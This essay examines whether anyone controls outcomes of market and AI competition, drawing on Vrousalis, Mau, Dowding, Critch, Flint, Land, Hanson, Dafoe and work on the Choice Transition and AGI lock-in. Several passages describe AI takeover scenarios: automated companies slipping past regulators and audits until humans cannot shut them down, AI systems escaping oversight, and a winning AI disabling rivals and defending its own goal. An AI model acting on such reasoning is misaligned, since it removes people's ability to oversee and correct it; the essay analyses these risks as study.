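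Even if nobody controls a market, it doesn't follow that somebody should. Hayek thought that undesigned orders often serve people better than planned ones, because no planner can know everything that scattered buyers and sellers know. Roberts, who is on the other side of politics, gives Polychroniou a similar warning. He says some socialists came to object mainly to capitalism being out of control, and cared more about planning than about giving everyone equal power to resist being pushed around. The resulting command economies were a catastrophe.

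### Collective power without a shared plan

Vrousalis thinks a group can hold power together without planning anything together. In his account, structural domination involves a dominator, the person they dominate, and a "regulator" that keeps the relation in place. Suppose Eve falls into a pit on a desert island, and Adam will pull her out only if she does all the housework forever. Adam dominates Eve, but this is just one person taking advantage of another. If a third party were pushing only women into pits, Vrousalis would count the domination as structural, because the third party would be a regulator.

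A regulator can be a person, a role or a norm. It must uphold the relation in a way that has some social meaning, so a man who trips over a wire and accidentally kills a feminist leader is not a regulator of patriarchy. Under capitalism the main regulator is the state, which enforces ownership of factories and shops.

Vrousalis imagines a prison with 990 prisoners and 10 guards to show that dominators need no common plan. He calls it Catallaxy Prison, after Hayek's word for the order that a market produces. Prisoners can become guards by squeezing through gaps in their cells, but so few get through that guards remain about 1% of the population for as long as the prison exists, though nobody planned that figure. All 1,000 people could live freely without a prison, but the guards would be worse off, so they have an interest in keeping it. Each guard can keep order for selfish reasons, and may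 even wrongly expect that the others won't bother. The guards collectively have power over the prisoners without ever intending to act together.

The same people can share control of one feature of a system while nobody controls another. The guards seem to share control of whether the prison survives, since its survival suits them and it would presumably close if they all wanted it gone. They can influence the 1% figure by watching the gaps, but nobody controls it, because none of them has to want that particular figure and it also depends on how fast the prison grows.

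In a second version, guards and prisoners elect a warden to improve everyone's life within the limits of the prison. They now make a joint decision, but the prison goes on as before, even if none of the voters intended to preserve it. Vrousalis thinks liberal capitalism is like this. If he is right, we can't conclude from elections that voters chose everything that persists under the governments they elect.

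The argument works only if whatever serves the guards as a group also serves each guard, and multipolar traps don't meet that condition. Even when it holds, a guard might leave the work to others, and Vrousalis suggests that guards could watch one another and punish slackers. The prison example shows how people can maintain an arrangement they like without agreeing to do so, but it gives no reason to think that people control an arrangement they all regret.

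### Domination by a system

Roberts and the philosopher Søren Mau, both drawing on Marx, put less emphasis on those who dominate. On Roberts's reading, Marx thinks markets dominate everyone, including capitalists, because each person's livelihood depends on the unpredictable decisions of many others. *'The Mute Compulsion of Economic Relations'* (Mau 2021) describes how such power works. Feudal lords needed force, or the threat of it, to make peasants work for them, but capitalists need only own the means of production, because people without them have to sell their labour to eat. Mau distinguishes this economic power, which changes people's surroundings, from violence, which acts on their bodies, and ideology, which acts on their beliefs.

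Mau calls this power impersonal for four reasons. It belongs to a social logic rather than to a person or group. It doesn't tie workers to any particular employer, though they can't leave employers as a class without losing their livelihood. Some of its effects, such as a change in prices, are not the act of anyone in particular. It works on people's environment instead of addressing them directly. Competition also forces capitalists to keep up with the average firm in their trade. Mau writes that during an economic crisis "No one is in control".

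But Mau does not think everyone is equally powerless. He argues that the market has power over everyone only because most people have no other way to live, and that the same competition that constrains capitalists also strengthens them as a class. For example, unemployment makes workers compete for jobs, which makes them easier to discipline. Some people can therefore have far more power than others in an economy that nobody controls.

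Vrousalis objects to saying that a structure dominates anyone. The roof of a cathedral gives the walls the power to support one another, but the roof doesn't have that power itself. Similarly, laws and market norms enable capitalists to dominate workers, but the capitalists do the dominating. In his blog post about the article, he adds that jailers are caught up in the prison system too, though they are not constrained in the way prisoners are.

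The disagreement is partly about words, and control needs a different test from domination. The market pressure that Roberts describes consists entirely of people's decisions, but each person has to take it as given. So no one person controls it, though all of them together might.

### Profit without control

Dowding's idea of systematic luck implies that those who gain from an outcome need not control it. He told Boag in a *New Philosopher* interview that the idea came partly from thinking about British farmers. After the Second World War they were only about 2% of voters and had no special strength in marginal seats, yet both Conservative and Labour governments often did what they wanted. One explanation was that farming was strategically important, so the government wanted much the same things as the farmers. Someone who always votes with the majority is lucky in the same way, because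 she wins every time even though she has only one vote, like the people who always lose.

In a test that Lukes and Haglund quote, Dowding counts people as powerful, rather than merely lucky, if they can respond when somebody challenges their interests. By that test, many people have both power and luck. Dowding says that finance capitalists, for example, could intervene if they needed to.

Abizadeh (2025), in *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*, thinks this division attributes too much to luck. He imagines a mafia godfather whose men kill a police officer before the godfather knows the officer is investigating him. The godfather did nothing, but his men would have tried to do whatever else he wanted. Abizadeh's more realistic example is the owner of a giant company, whose government keeps taxes low because it knows he would otherwise move the company abroad. *Up Close and Personal*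 describes a real case, in which communities competed for a new Amazon headquarters. When places rewrite their laws before any employer has asked, somebody seems to have power over them, even if only employers as a class.

Abizadeh asks whether the outcome would have come about if the agent had favoured it, which is close to the definition of control used here. The godfather meets this test, but the farmers might not. If they had suddenly wanted Britain to stop growing its own food, a government worried about supplies would probably have refused. They benefited from the policy but, on this account, had little control over it. The distinction matters in practice because, as Dowding told Boag, stopping people who act to preserve their privileges takes different measures from changing a system that preserves those privileges without anyone intending it.

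### A power that needs millions

The participants may be able to change the result together even if they have never tried, just as a boxer still has a strong punch when she is asleep. Dowding treats power as a capacity that somebody can have without using, and Abizadeh also separates having a power from exercising it.

Abizadeh extends this to groups. Three killers push a car over a cliff with a man tied up in the boot. Any two of them could have done it, but one could not, so no single killer's push was necessary or sufficient. He still thinks each has some power together with the others, and each is a partial cause of the death. Each killer belongs to two of the three pairs that could have done it.

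This way of counting gives odd results for large groups. Suppose a million customers boycott a company, and 600,000 would have been enough. Each customer belongs to 60% of the smallest groups that could have done it, almost the same as the 67% for each killer. That may be a fair measure of how much each contributed once everyone had joined in, but it is a poor guide to what any of them could have achieved beforehand. If the other two killers had each tossed a coin to decide whether to join, the third would have made the difference half the time. If the other 999,999 customers had done the same, about 500,000 would have joined, give or take a few thousand at most, so the remaining customer's chance of bringing the total to 600,000 would have been practically zero.

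A million people can still have a power that none of them has alone. The argument that they share control relies on the claim that the result would change if they acted differently, but control depends on whether it would change if they wanted something different. Bill and Rose already want to swap caps, but wanting to doesn't help them without a way to bind themselves.

Sweden's drivers were once in a similar position. They kept to the left until 1967. Moving to the right would have worked if they had all done it at once, but anyone who tried it alone would have hit somebody. They switched together on 3 September because parliament had passed a law and the state had put up new signs and fixed the hour. This didn't give the drivers control, since more than 80% of voters had chosen to stay on the left in a 1955 referendum. The politicians got the change they wanted because they could make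 millions of people switch at once.

So a group has such a power only if it has a way to turn its members' wants into joint action, such as an election, a union or a contract that courts will enforce. Without one, the group does not have the power, though it might acquire it. The number of people who have to act together can also grow. Mau cites the writer Jasper Bernes, who argues that global supply chains have made it impossible for workers to take over production in one country alone, so they would have to do it everywhere at once.

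Doing nothing can also be a use of power. Abizadeh describes a farmer who needs rain and owns a machine that can make it. It rains anyway, so she leaves the machine off. She didn't cause the rain, but she ensured it, because she was watching the sky and would have switched the machine on if needed. A parliament that would step in if a market went badly has some control over that market even in years when it passes no laws. A million customers who would hate the same result but have no way to act on it together have no such control.

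### From employers to AI companies

These philosophers write mostly about employers, workers and governments, and some of their premises apply to AI better than others.

The reply to Thompson applies easily to developers. The head of an AI company who cuts testing short because a rival is about to release a model could wait without going hungry, so the company has a choice. Roberts's point about replacement applies too. If customers leave for the rival, the company controls its own release date but has much less control over the industry's pace. However, because there are few leading developers, one dropping out changes more than one factory closing among thousands, and a handful of companies can at least try to reach an agreement.

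Vrousalis's prison example fits only some outcomes of AI competition. If light regulation suits every developer and investor, and each can afford to lobby for it alone, they may keep the rules light without any common plan. They would then share some control over the law. But if all the developers would prefer a slower race and each speeds up for fear of the others, slowing down would serve the group but not a developer who did it alone. The example then gives no reason to think that the developers control the speed.

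Investors vary more in how much power they have. A teacher whose pension fund owns shares in a chip maker may profit greatly from an AI race, but she is lucky rather than powerful in Dowding's sense, because she could do nothing if governments banned the chips. A fund large enough to replace a company's directors could respond to a ban, and the directors might try to guess its wishes without being asked.

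Users are like Barry's consumers, and they too have unequal weight. A bank that buys AI services for 50,000 employees counts for much more than someone with a single subscription. Some users also resemble Mau's workers, because they can change supplier but can't stop using AI without losing their jobs. Their purchases show which product they prefer, but almost nothing about whether they wanted their profession to depend on such products.

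Of the argument's premises, the one that applies least well to AI agents is that every step is somebody's decision. When a company's purchasing agent negotiates with a supplier's sales agent a thousand times a day, the people involved may have decided only to switch the agents on. Those people still have some control if the agents do what they were meant to do and somebody notices when they don't. If the agents have goals of their own, they would also have to be counted among those who share control.

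## The case that the process or its winners hold control

Companies, customers and AI agents can enter or leave a competition while it continues. Some writers conclude that the competition steers the future, whatever the people in it want. Others think the winners end up in control, because they get the world they want. The two claims need separate treatment because a process could have a direction with nobody in charge, and winners could take control of a process that previously had no direction.

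### A process that survives its participants

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch describes processes that tend to continue regardless of who performs the steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if one walker gets distracted, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is "agent-agnostic" because whoever is in front chooses the path, and the person in front may change along the way. He adds that it can be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to persuade one member to stay away.

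Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped Critch with the idea and posts online as tkgilbert, explains the idea in terms of roles. Knowing whether a market has monopolies, unions and effective regulators often helps more in predicting what the market will do than knowing what one firm is planning.

In Critch's main example, the "production web", researchers publish a method that lets software combine language with planning, and competing companies use it to build management assistants. The assistants analyze a firm's cash flow and staff and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers soon find that the software can do nearly all of their work, and companies that are slow to automate fall behind.

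The most automated companies make deals faster, so they trade more and more with one another. Property, construction and utility companies, together with robotic factories that can build almost anything, eventually need nothing from outside. One company develops software that can do engineering, including upgrading the management software. Within a few years, most of these companies have replaced all their human workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

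At first people do well, because the web sells them goods very cheaply. But the companies switch to digital currencies because human-run banks are too slow, which leaves regulators without the payment records they need for audits. Even worried board members can't tell whether the companies are serving people or just keeping them content. Courts can do little, because competition law is based on harm to consumers, and consumers are getting bargains. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' goals threaten human survival, people depend on the companies' well-defended factories and can't shut them down. The companies gradually use up or destroy the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need and machines don't.

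Critch then retells the story with some of the roles changed. In one version, software replaces engineers before it replaces managers. In another, banks automate too and governments demand detailed reports. But countries with looser rules attract the companies and boom, so stricter countries relax their rules or lose importance. People still die out in each version. Critch also describes a war between two countries that deter each other by threatening total retaliation. A faulty detection system starts the war, whether machines launch the weapons or misinformed officers give the order.

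Critch compares competitive pressure to a control loop that keeps the world moving towards faster production, whichever jobs disappear first. The retellings illustrate this idea but don't test it, since Critch chose their endings. A version where countries agreed on common rules early enough might end differently.

The story also depends on an assumption about the software. The companies' owners presumably want to survive. If the companies did what their owners wanted, the owners could order them to protect the water supply, or could support a law requiring every company to do so. Critch rules this out by supposing that the companies' real objectives are opaque networks of parameters, shaped by whatever brought commercial success early on. But if those objectives count as wants, and the future conforms to them, then AI systems share control of it.

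A group walking to a restaurant could lose any one member without changing course, but it is going there because its members want to eat there. If they all came to prefer another restaurant, they would go to that one instead. So a process can survive the loss of any participant and still be under the participants' shared control.

Critch doesn't claim that such processes are agents. He offers an informal way to define them as agents but advises against using it. He thinks we can blame a disaster either on many agents or on competitive pressure, just as we can describe a human body in terms of either chemistry or biology. The remedy under the first description is to give every agent a strong preference against pushing humanity aside, and under the second it is to reduce the pressure.

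### Steering without wanting

A process can steer without being an agent. In *The ground of optimization* (2020), Alex Flint defines an optimising system as one that tends to move from a wide range of starting states towards a much smaller set of target states, even when something disturbs it. A ball in a valley rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the slopes, and if someone pushes it partway back up, it rolls down again. A satellite in orbit is not an optimising system, because if something knocks it off course, it follows a new orbit rather than returning to the old one.

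Flint applies the definition to whole systems, such as a team of builders together with their materials and plans. If someone removes a wall at night, the builders put it back the next day. Here we can identify who does the work, but often we can't. A tree grows towards its full size and will sprout a new trunk if someone cuts it down, though no part of the tree directs its growth. If competition led to more automation from almost any starting point, and did so again after every strike or new law, it would be an optimising system too.

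That is still not control, because a ball has no wants that could have been different. Flint makes a similar point about how easily a tiny change can give a system a new target. Changing a few numbers in a robot's memory could make it carry a vase to a different place, but no tiny change will make a ball roll anywhere except the bottom of its valley. A tree is somewhere in between, because it would need the same genetic change in all of its cells to grow leaves of another shape.

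A market is more like the tree than the robot. No single part of it contains the goal of increasing automation, so anyone who wants a different result has to change the incentives of thousands of companies. A parliament might do this with a tax or a ban. The legislators would then have some control over the result, but the market had none before they acted.

Abram Demski makes a related distinction in *Selection vs Control* (2019). A selection process can try many options, get feedback on each and keep the best. A control process gets only one attempt and has to correct its course as it goes, like a heat-seeking missile. Demski counts thermostats as simple controllers, so a controller in his sense doesn't have to want anything either. He classes natural selection as a selection process.

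If competition is a selection process, it selects among the thousands of companies in a market and keeps those that make money. It can't select the best of many futures in the same way, because the world has only one and nobody can go back and try again. Competition can therefore be very good at finding profitable companies without having any tendency to correct the course of the world as a whole, as in Critch's story, where companies keep getting better at production until their human customers are dead.

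Selection can still discipline people who plan ahead. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes a slow outer process, such as bankruptcy, that trains and constrains faster planning inside it. A company's managers can compare a hundred plans in an afternoon, but they may be wrong about all of them. Bankruptcy takes years and wastes a lot of money, but it depends on whether the plan worked. The managers supply all the foresight, and bankruptcy only affects which of them remain.

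### Capital that grows in order to grow

The philosopher Nick Land goes much further than Critch and says that capital has a purpose of its own. In *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* (2017), he describes capitalism as positive feedback, in which commerce and industry keep speeding each other up. He says this process "grows in order to grow" and that mankind is "its temporary host, not its master". He also thinks the acceleration leaves people less time to make decisions, so by the time they start to discuss the problem it is probably too late.

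In *Teleoplexy*, Land connects this acceleration with saving, which moves resources from immediate consumption into better means of production. Suppose two bakeries each earn 10% a year on what they own. One reinvests all of it, and the other reinvests half and spends the rest. After 50 years, the first will be about 117 times its original size and the second about 11 times. If this happened throughout an economy, most of the wealth would end up in businesses that reinvest everything.

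The arithmetic explains the growth even if the ovens have no purpose. A wildfire also grows by positive feedback, because its heat dries out and ignites the next trees, but few people would say that it aims to grow. The bakers do have purposes, and the first baker might be saving for her grandchildren.

Land also makes part of the claim true by definition. He writes that anything able to keep feeding this acceleration must be capital, so no example of acceleration without capital could count against him. In 2013, Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams proposed keeping technological acceleration while getting rid of capitalism. Land uses his definition to dismiss their plan, but a definition can't show whether the plan would work.

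Elsewhere Land gives a reason to doubt that capital has a single aim. 421's *Nick Land* quotes him as writing that capital is "essentially capitals, at war". Competing capitals could each have an aim without capital as a whole having one. *The Ecstasy of Acceleration*, a scholarly article on Land's idea of capital, accepts that he has noticed real and important tendencies in capitalism. But it finds contradictions in his account that cast doubt on whether capital is breaking free of people, and it contrasts his vision of where capital is heading with the threat of a climate crisis. Severe enough climate damage could stop growth well before capital got there.

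*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026) restates Land's view in a more testable form. It argues that competition among advanced AI systems favours those that value intelligence for its own sake. A system that only wanted to make paperclips would have to preserve its idea of a paperclip as its understanding of physics changed, refuse changes that would make it more adaptable, and hold off rivals that didn't have to do either. Intelligence helps in many environments, while a claw helps an animal in only one kind, so on this view selection leads towards more intelligence. The essay doesn't predict that the result will be good for people.

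A reader objects that ants are enormously successful without being clever. Simple AI agents that copied themselves quickly and with few resources might likewise beat more intelligent ones by being fast, numerous and varied. The essay has no experiment to settle this, though it lists results that would count against its view, such as agents with narrow goals regularly beating agents that pursue intelligence. Even if the essay is right, selection would have a direction without wanting anything, much as a river runs downhill.

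### Selection that goes round in circles

Selection doesn't need to have a direction. Suppose three kinds of AI agent trade with one another. Trusting agents believe what they hear, cheats lie, and checkers verify everything. Cheats do well where most agents are trusting, so they spread. Checkers then spread because they catch the cheats. Once few cheats are left, checking is a waste of effort, so trusting agents replace the checkers, and the cheats can come back.

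Rock-paper-scissors has the same structure, since each option beats one rival and loses to the other. Male side-blotched lizards in California compete the same way. Aggressive orange-throated males take territory from blue-throated ones, yellow-throated males sneak past the orange ones to mate, and blue-throated males guard their mates well enough to keep the yellow ones away.

In the simplest model, a type gains as much from meeting the rival it beats as it loses from meeting the rival that beats it. If *r*, *p* and *s* are the shares of rock, paper and scissors in the population, their growth rates are:

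- rock: *s* − *p*
- paper: *r* − *s*
- scissors: *p* − *r*

These rates always add up to zero, so the product *r* × *p* × *s* never changes. If the population is half rock, a quarter paper and a quarter scissors, the product is 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.03125, and the population will circle forever through mixtures with that product. If an accident then changes the shares to 60%, 20% and 20%, the product falls to 0.024, so the population follows a wider loop and never returns to the old one.

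Flint would count a loop as a target if the population returned to it after a disturbance. This population doesn't, so it is like the satellite that stays in its new orbit. Late in the essay, Flint gives a satellite as an example of a stable loop, but his earlier verdict fits his definition better.

The model behaves differently when gains and losses are unequal. If types gain more from winning than they lose from losing, the population spirals in towards equal shares, which is a stable target. If they lose more than they gain, the swings grow until one type is close to extinction. In a population of limited size, chance could then eliminate it, so the final winner would also depend on chance. If scissors died out first, paper would replace rock, but if rock died out first, scissors would replace paper.

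Every type in these models is under pressure from a rival, even when the population has no lasting direction. So intense pressure on companies doesn't show that their market is heading towards a particular outcome. Automation may well be different, since a cheaper way of making something usually stays cheaper. But anyone who says competition leads to full automation has to show that people won't find reasons to go back, as the trusting agents' customers might after enough fraud.

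*When "yang" goes wrong* (Joe Carlsmith, 2024) quotes Alexander calling Moloch and similar forces "the current rulers of the universe". Alexander personifies the system only to stress that it isn't an agent, though taken literally, the phrase would mean that the process is in control. Unlike a ruler, whom people could try to bargain with or overthrow, a cycle of cheats and checkers contains nobody who could agree to end it.

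### Whether the winners control what they win

Unlike the competition itself, the competitors can want things. If competition keeps rewarding those who give up other values for power, the survivors might all value growth and resources for their own sake. They would live in a world devoted to growth and be entirely satisfied with it. It seems odd to say that nobody controls a world that is exactly as its inhabitants want it.

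But someone can get what they want without having control. A director casting a western might pick an actor who loves horses, and the actor would spend a happy summer riding. If he had hated horses, the director would have hired someone else, and the film would have had just as much riding. The actor gets what he wants, but the director controls how much riding there is.

Nobody directs blind selection. Assadi's imagined settlers reach the most stars because they care only about building more ships. If they had cared about concert halls instead, another group of shipbuilders would have overtaken them, and the stars would still have filled with shipbuilders. The settlers' wants affected who won, but had almost no effect on what kind of world the winners would live in.

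The settlers lack control because anyone who wanted something else would have lost to someone who didn't. Selection giving them their wants would not be enough to deprive them of control. Natural selection shaped people's appetites, but a hungry woman still controls what she cooks for dinner. People can even act against the pressures that produced them. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* notes that they invented birth control and built monasteries.

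This could change once the competition is over. Suppose the shipbuilders hold every star they can reach, have no rivals left and can stop new ones from appearing. If they all then came to want concert halls, they could build some without being overtaken. The future would now depend on what they wanted, even though their wants had little to do with how the competition turned out.

The best argument that the winners hold control starts from Demski's point that selection often produces good controllers, as evolution did when it produced animals. A blind process could therefore end with agents who understand their situation and deliberately defend it. If those agents were AI systems, they would control the future after an initial period when nobody was in control.

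To hold control, the winners would also have to stop competing with one another. In a faster version of Critch's story, automated trading organisations cover the Earth with factories that build more factories. Each factory takes about six hours to assemble and then produces five more a day until its resources run out. To avoid a conflict, three of the organisations divide the planet and the space above it into a sector each, which they expand and fortify as fast as they can in case of a later war. Together they control where the borders are, but if all three would rather build more slowly and none dares to, they are in a multipolar trap and none of them controls the pace.

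A single winner wouldn't have that problem, but it would still have to keep its position. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* considers an AI system with a foolish goal that gets far enough ahead to disable all its rivals and make its lead permanent. The essay calls this "the real crux" and accepts that it is possible, but argues that the winner would still have to watch for new threats, repair itself and police its own descendants. These tasks would take a great deal of intelligence, so the pressure towards more intelligence would continue.

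The winner could find it difficult to police its descendants. Suppose it has 1,000 distant outposts, and each independently has a 0.1% chance per century of escaping its control. The chance that all of them remain under control for a century is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. Over a thousand years, it falls to about 1 in 22,000. However, one escaped outpost might not matter if its neighbours could quickly overpower it, and a system that copied itself exactly and checked the copies might reduce each outpost's risk far below 0.1%.

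A system can also need to stay intelligent without needing to change its goals. A night guard has to stay alert, but he doesn't have to value alertness more than the building. A winner could know that its goal was an accident of its training and still use everything it had to protect that goal. According to the essay, such a capable system probably wouldn't keep the goal, but people usually go on liking cake after they learn that evolution gave them their taste for sugar.

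## The case that lack of control is normal or temporary

A future that nobody controls may not be a special kind of future, for two reasons. Perhaps nobody has ever controlled the long run, in which case the description fits all of history. The lack of control may also be temporary, with competition continuing much as it always has until some winner secures its position.

### Competition as the normal state

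The economist Robin Hanson expects an evolutionary future to be good and thinks there is nothing new about it. Natural selection has shaped bodies, minds and preferences for about four billion years, and in recent centuries ever larger organisations have made people unusually rich. Nobody directed the process as a whole. Hanson thinks the resulting lives have on average been worth living, so he credits competition with what has gone right.

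Hanson expects his descendants' values to keep changing as their world changes, and this doesn't worry him much. If people came to communicate mainly by text, for example, most of them might lose interest in music and enjoy some written art instead, and he would accept that. He thinks it would be far more dangerous to put a single AI in charge of everything to prevent such changes, because a single global system could decay with no competitor left to replace it.

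Competition's good record is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because the people judging it descend from the winners, and competition shaped their tastes too. Foragers who lost their land to farmers might have judged it differently.

Assadi's argument that growth may run out and population catch up draws on Hanson's *This is the Dream Time* (2009). Hanson also thinks the present is a strange exception. He calculates that even if income doubled only once a century, it would grow by a factor of about 10^3000 in a million years, while the galaxy has only about 10^70 atoms. Some groups, such as the Hutterites, keep having many children even in rich countries. Hanson expects such groups to grow faster than the economy until most people live near subsistence, unless strong central controls prevent it.

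The limit on growth is hard to dispute, but the claim about population depends on whether the children stay in the group. Suppose a group that makes up one in 100,000 people doubles every 25 years while everyone else's numbers stay the same. It will be half the population in about 415 years, but if half of each new generation leaves and lives like the neighbours, the group won't grow at all. A reader of Hanson's essay adds that whoever is in charge may restrict births wherever they start to cause problems.

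For now, wealth protects people from the consequences of their mistakes, so they can act on beliefs and values that would have ruined their ancestors. Hanson calls this period the "dream time", borrowing a term used for Aboriginal Australian beliefs. He expects our distant descendants to live more as our foraging ancestors did, in scattered communities where little changes and people are no longer protected from the consequences of harmful illusions.

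If Hanson is right, lack of control is normal over most of history, but the present is an exception. He accepts that a few decisions in this period, perhaps about nuclear weapons or robots, could permanently change the options of everyone who comes later. That gives people today more reason to care who controls the future.

### Technologies that are hard to refuse

Allan Dafoe's work on technology covers decades and centuries, far less time than Hanson's argument. In 2015, Dafoe proposed "military–economic adaptationism," a theory to explain why some technological changes seem to happen regardless of what people want.

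Historians who study one invention find people arguing and making choices, and tend to conclude that people decide what technology becomes. Scholars who study long periods find trends that don't seem to depend on anyone's decisions. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Dafoe compares these scholars to people studying water. One group shows that wind makes waves, and another shows that falling rocks do. A third notices that the water level follows the moon, but can't say why. The first two groups would be wrong to dismiss the link to the moon just because nobody has explained it yet.

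Dafoe's explanation is that selection acts at several levels. An inventor can build whatever she likes in her workshop, but she has to compete for the money to spread it widely. Her country has to compete with other countries, some of which may attack it. Even a country that beats all its rivals can fail if it ruins its own environment. Dafoe accepts the old saying that technology only opens a door, but adds that military and economic competition forces people through it.

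Competition can do this without an actual war or bankruptcy, because people try to anticipate both. A government may drop a policy because it expects the policy to weaken the country, just as an aircraft designer tests a wing in a wind tunnel to avoid crashing a plane.

Dafoe's main example is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled for more than two centuries. By his account, the government gathered the gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns, until the skill was lost. Some historians think Japan kept many more guns than this story suggests. In 1853, the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships and demonstrated his cannons. He gave the Japanese white flags so they could signal when they wanted a bombardment to stop, and promised to return with more ships. After about 15 years of upheaval, Japan's new leaders set out to learn everything they could about Western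 industry.

The Japanese had a real choice about guns, but only while stronger countries left them alone. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, points out that the sea gave them extra time. The sea was a defensive advantage of the kind Assadi describes, until steamships ended it.

It is less clear that nobody was in control in 1853. The American government wanted Japan to open its ports, and Japan opened them, so the Japanese had lost control to another country. But the United States surely didn't want an industrialised Japan to fight it later for control of the Pacific. Competition can therefore force a country to act because another country is getting what it wants, and we have to look at the longer run to find an outcome that neither side chose.

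Dafoe says few historical cases are this clear, because countries also copy neighbours they admire. So the Japanese case shows how the mechanism works, but not how often it determines the outcome. He also accepts that military competition has declined a lot, although warnings about falling behind an adversary still persuade governments to change course.

### Whether missing coordination explains anything

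If lack of coordination is normal, blaming it for the world's problems may not explain much. A dialogue written in reply to Alexander's essay makes this point with a second Canaanite god, Mot, the god of death, who stands for missing technology. Carl tells his friend Allen that nearly all suffering is Mot's fault. He says people die of diseases because nobody has invented the cures, and they stay poor because nobody has invented better machines.

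Allen objects that no single force is holding technology back. People start with no technology, and progress is hard. Carl agrees and asks why the same isn't true of coordination. Allen answers that people could just agree to act together, whereas they can't just have a cure for cancer.

Carl thinks "just agree" leaves out most of the work of coordinating. Before strangers could safely invest in a business together, somebody had to invent the limited liability company, which Carl considers as important as the steam engine. People also have to negotiate an agreement, build trust and stop anyone from hijacking the result. Fascist and communist dictators both won power by promising cooperation. Carl concludes that coordination comes in degrees, and compares dividing the world into coordination successes and failures to calling every car that can't do 80 miles an hour a technology failure.

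He is right that Moloch isn't a cause. Incentives already explain why scientists waste time on grant applications, and adding a demon doesn't improve the explanation. But missing coordination differs from missing technology. A cure helps patients, while a faster way to write grant applications might only lead every scientist to write more. One reader of the dialogue also points out that coordination often comes first, because the technologies people develop depend on how they decide to spend their money.

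Carl's argument still allows us to describe some outcomes as ones nobody controls, even if that doesn't explain them. If people start out disagreeing, as he says, then by default nobody is in control, and anyone who wants something else has to build it.

A default can be very different from the alternatives. Smallpox was a normal part of life for many centuries, but people eradicated it, and life without it is much better. Assadi similarly argues against extrapolating too much from the past. For most of history, nobody had the technology to run a world government that could solve global problems, so humanity's past failure to choose its course is limited evidence about whether it can do so in the future.

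### The Choice Transition

In *The Choice Transition*, Cotton-Barratt and Raymond D (2024) describe how the default, in which nobody is in control, might end. They treat history as shaped by a succession of forces. Physics explains how galaxies formed, biological evolution explains the dinosaurs, and culture explains much of what people did after they began to farm. Each force gave rise to the next without foresight.

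People can look ahead, but so far they plan well only on a small or medium scale, such as when building a bridge or vaccinating a population. Cotton-Barratt and Raymond D doubt that today's world, with its nuclear weapons and social media, is what people in the 1870s hoped for.

The Choice Transition is their name for a gradual shift after which deliberate, farsighted choice governs which new forces shape the world. They expect it if a powerful enough agent or coalition meets three conditions:

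- It sees far enough ahead to understand and shape new forces as they emerge.
- It cares a lot about long-term consequences.
- It can coordinate to do what it thinks would be good.

It would also have to keep its position by preventing outside forces from displacing it and managing internal ones, such as rivalry among its own officials.

In a Choice Transition, people with very different aims could share control of the world's direction without any one of them controlling it. They could go on making most decisions separately, as long as they noticed dangerous new dynamics early and could agree to avoid them. A liberal democracy with well-informed voters might meet these conditions.

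AI could bring the transition closer by improving forecasts and making agreements easier. For example, two governments might each give secret information to an AI negotiator, let the negotiators reach a deal, and then delete both to prevent leaks. AI could also concentrate power by making workers less necessary, so that fewer people would have to agree. AI systems themselves might end up in control, with or without human consent. If AI also automates research, all of this could happen quickly.

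But AI could delay the transition too. A company today can pursue some of its owners' values at the expense of profit, partly because its competitors can't expand overnight and have owners and employees with consciences. AI-run competitors might have neither limitation. *The Choice Transition* suggests that such systems would probably still work for people, who could eventually agree to end the competition. This might fail if too many systems escaped oversight.

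Cotton-Barratt and Raymond D's best guess is that a Choice Transition is very likely at some point. They don't calculate a probability, but arithmetic shows why someone might agree. Suppose there is a 1% chance each century that someone gains control of the long-run future, and that whoever gains control never loses it. The chance that someone is in control is then about 63% after 10,000 years and more than 99% after 50,000.

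The result changes a lot if either assumption is wrong. The chance per century might fall, since Hanson expects coordinating a whole civilisation to become much harder once it has spread through space. If the chance is 10% in the first century and halves every century, the total chance never rises above about 19%.

Control might also be temporary. Suppose someone gains it with a 1% chance per century when nobody has it, and whoever has it loses it with a 0.5% chance per century. In the very long run, the share of time in which someone is in control is:

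0.01 / (0.01 + 0.005) = 2/3

Nobody would be in control for the remaining third.

One reader of the essay doubts that control can last. He argues that evolution, culture and markets are all forms of competition, so whoever is in control would have to control every kind of competition forever, including competition within their own decision-making. Learning may require people to try variations and keep what works. If so, a civilisation that still wants to improve at anything would have to allow some selection, and variants that seek power could spread.

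### How long control could last

Bostrom's singleton hypothesis is an older version of the claim that someone will eventually take control. He hypothesized that life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, such as a world government or a dominant AI system.

One argument that lack of control is temporary is that the highest level of organisation has tended to rise. Single cells came before animals, and animals before ant colonies and wolf packs. In human history, small bands gave way to cities and empires, and then to a world economy dominated by one or a few superpowers. Assadi describes this trend but notes that no organism has ever included all of life. Competitors have grown larger without being reduced to one, so the trend doesn't show that only one will eventually remain.

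Even a singleton might not choose the long-run future. It could be uninterested in the long term and slowly give up its power. Conversely, a society could go through a Choice Transition without solving all of its internal coordination problems.

Past rulers have found it hard to keep anything the same for long. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) list several reasons in *AGI and Lock-in*, including foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, and technological or social changes that favour new values. They think artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost all human work, could overcome such problems. With AGI, they argue, people could preserve a detailed set of values perfectly and build institutions that would very probably pursue those values competently for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

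Assadi explains why AI might preserve values better than people do. Human leaders die, and their successors often disagree with them. Books can survive, but writing something down always loses information, and a book can't protect itself. An AI system needn't age, and it could respond to threats, keep copies of itself, and restore an earlier version if its goals changed.

Copies help because errors in one usually don't appear in the others. If each copy of a stored value has a 1 in 1,000 chance of damage before the next check, a majority of three copies will be damaged about 3 times in a million. With nine copies, a majority will be damaged about once in 8 trillion checks. But these figures assume that the copies fail independently, and an attack on all of them at once could still succeed. Copying also can't correct a mistake in the original values.

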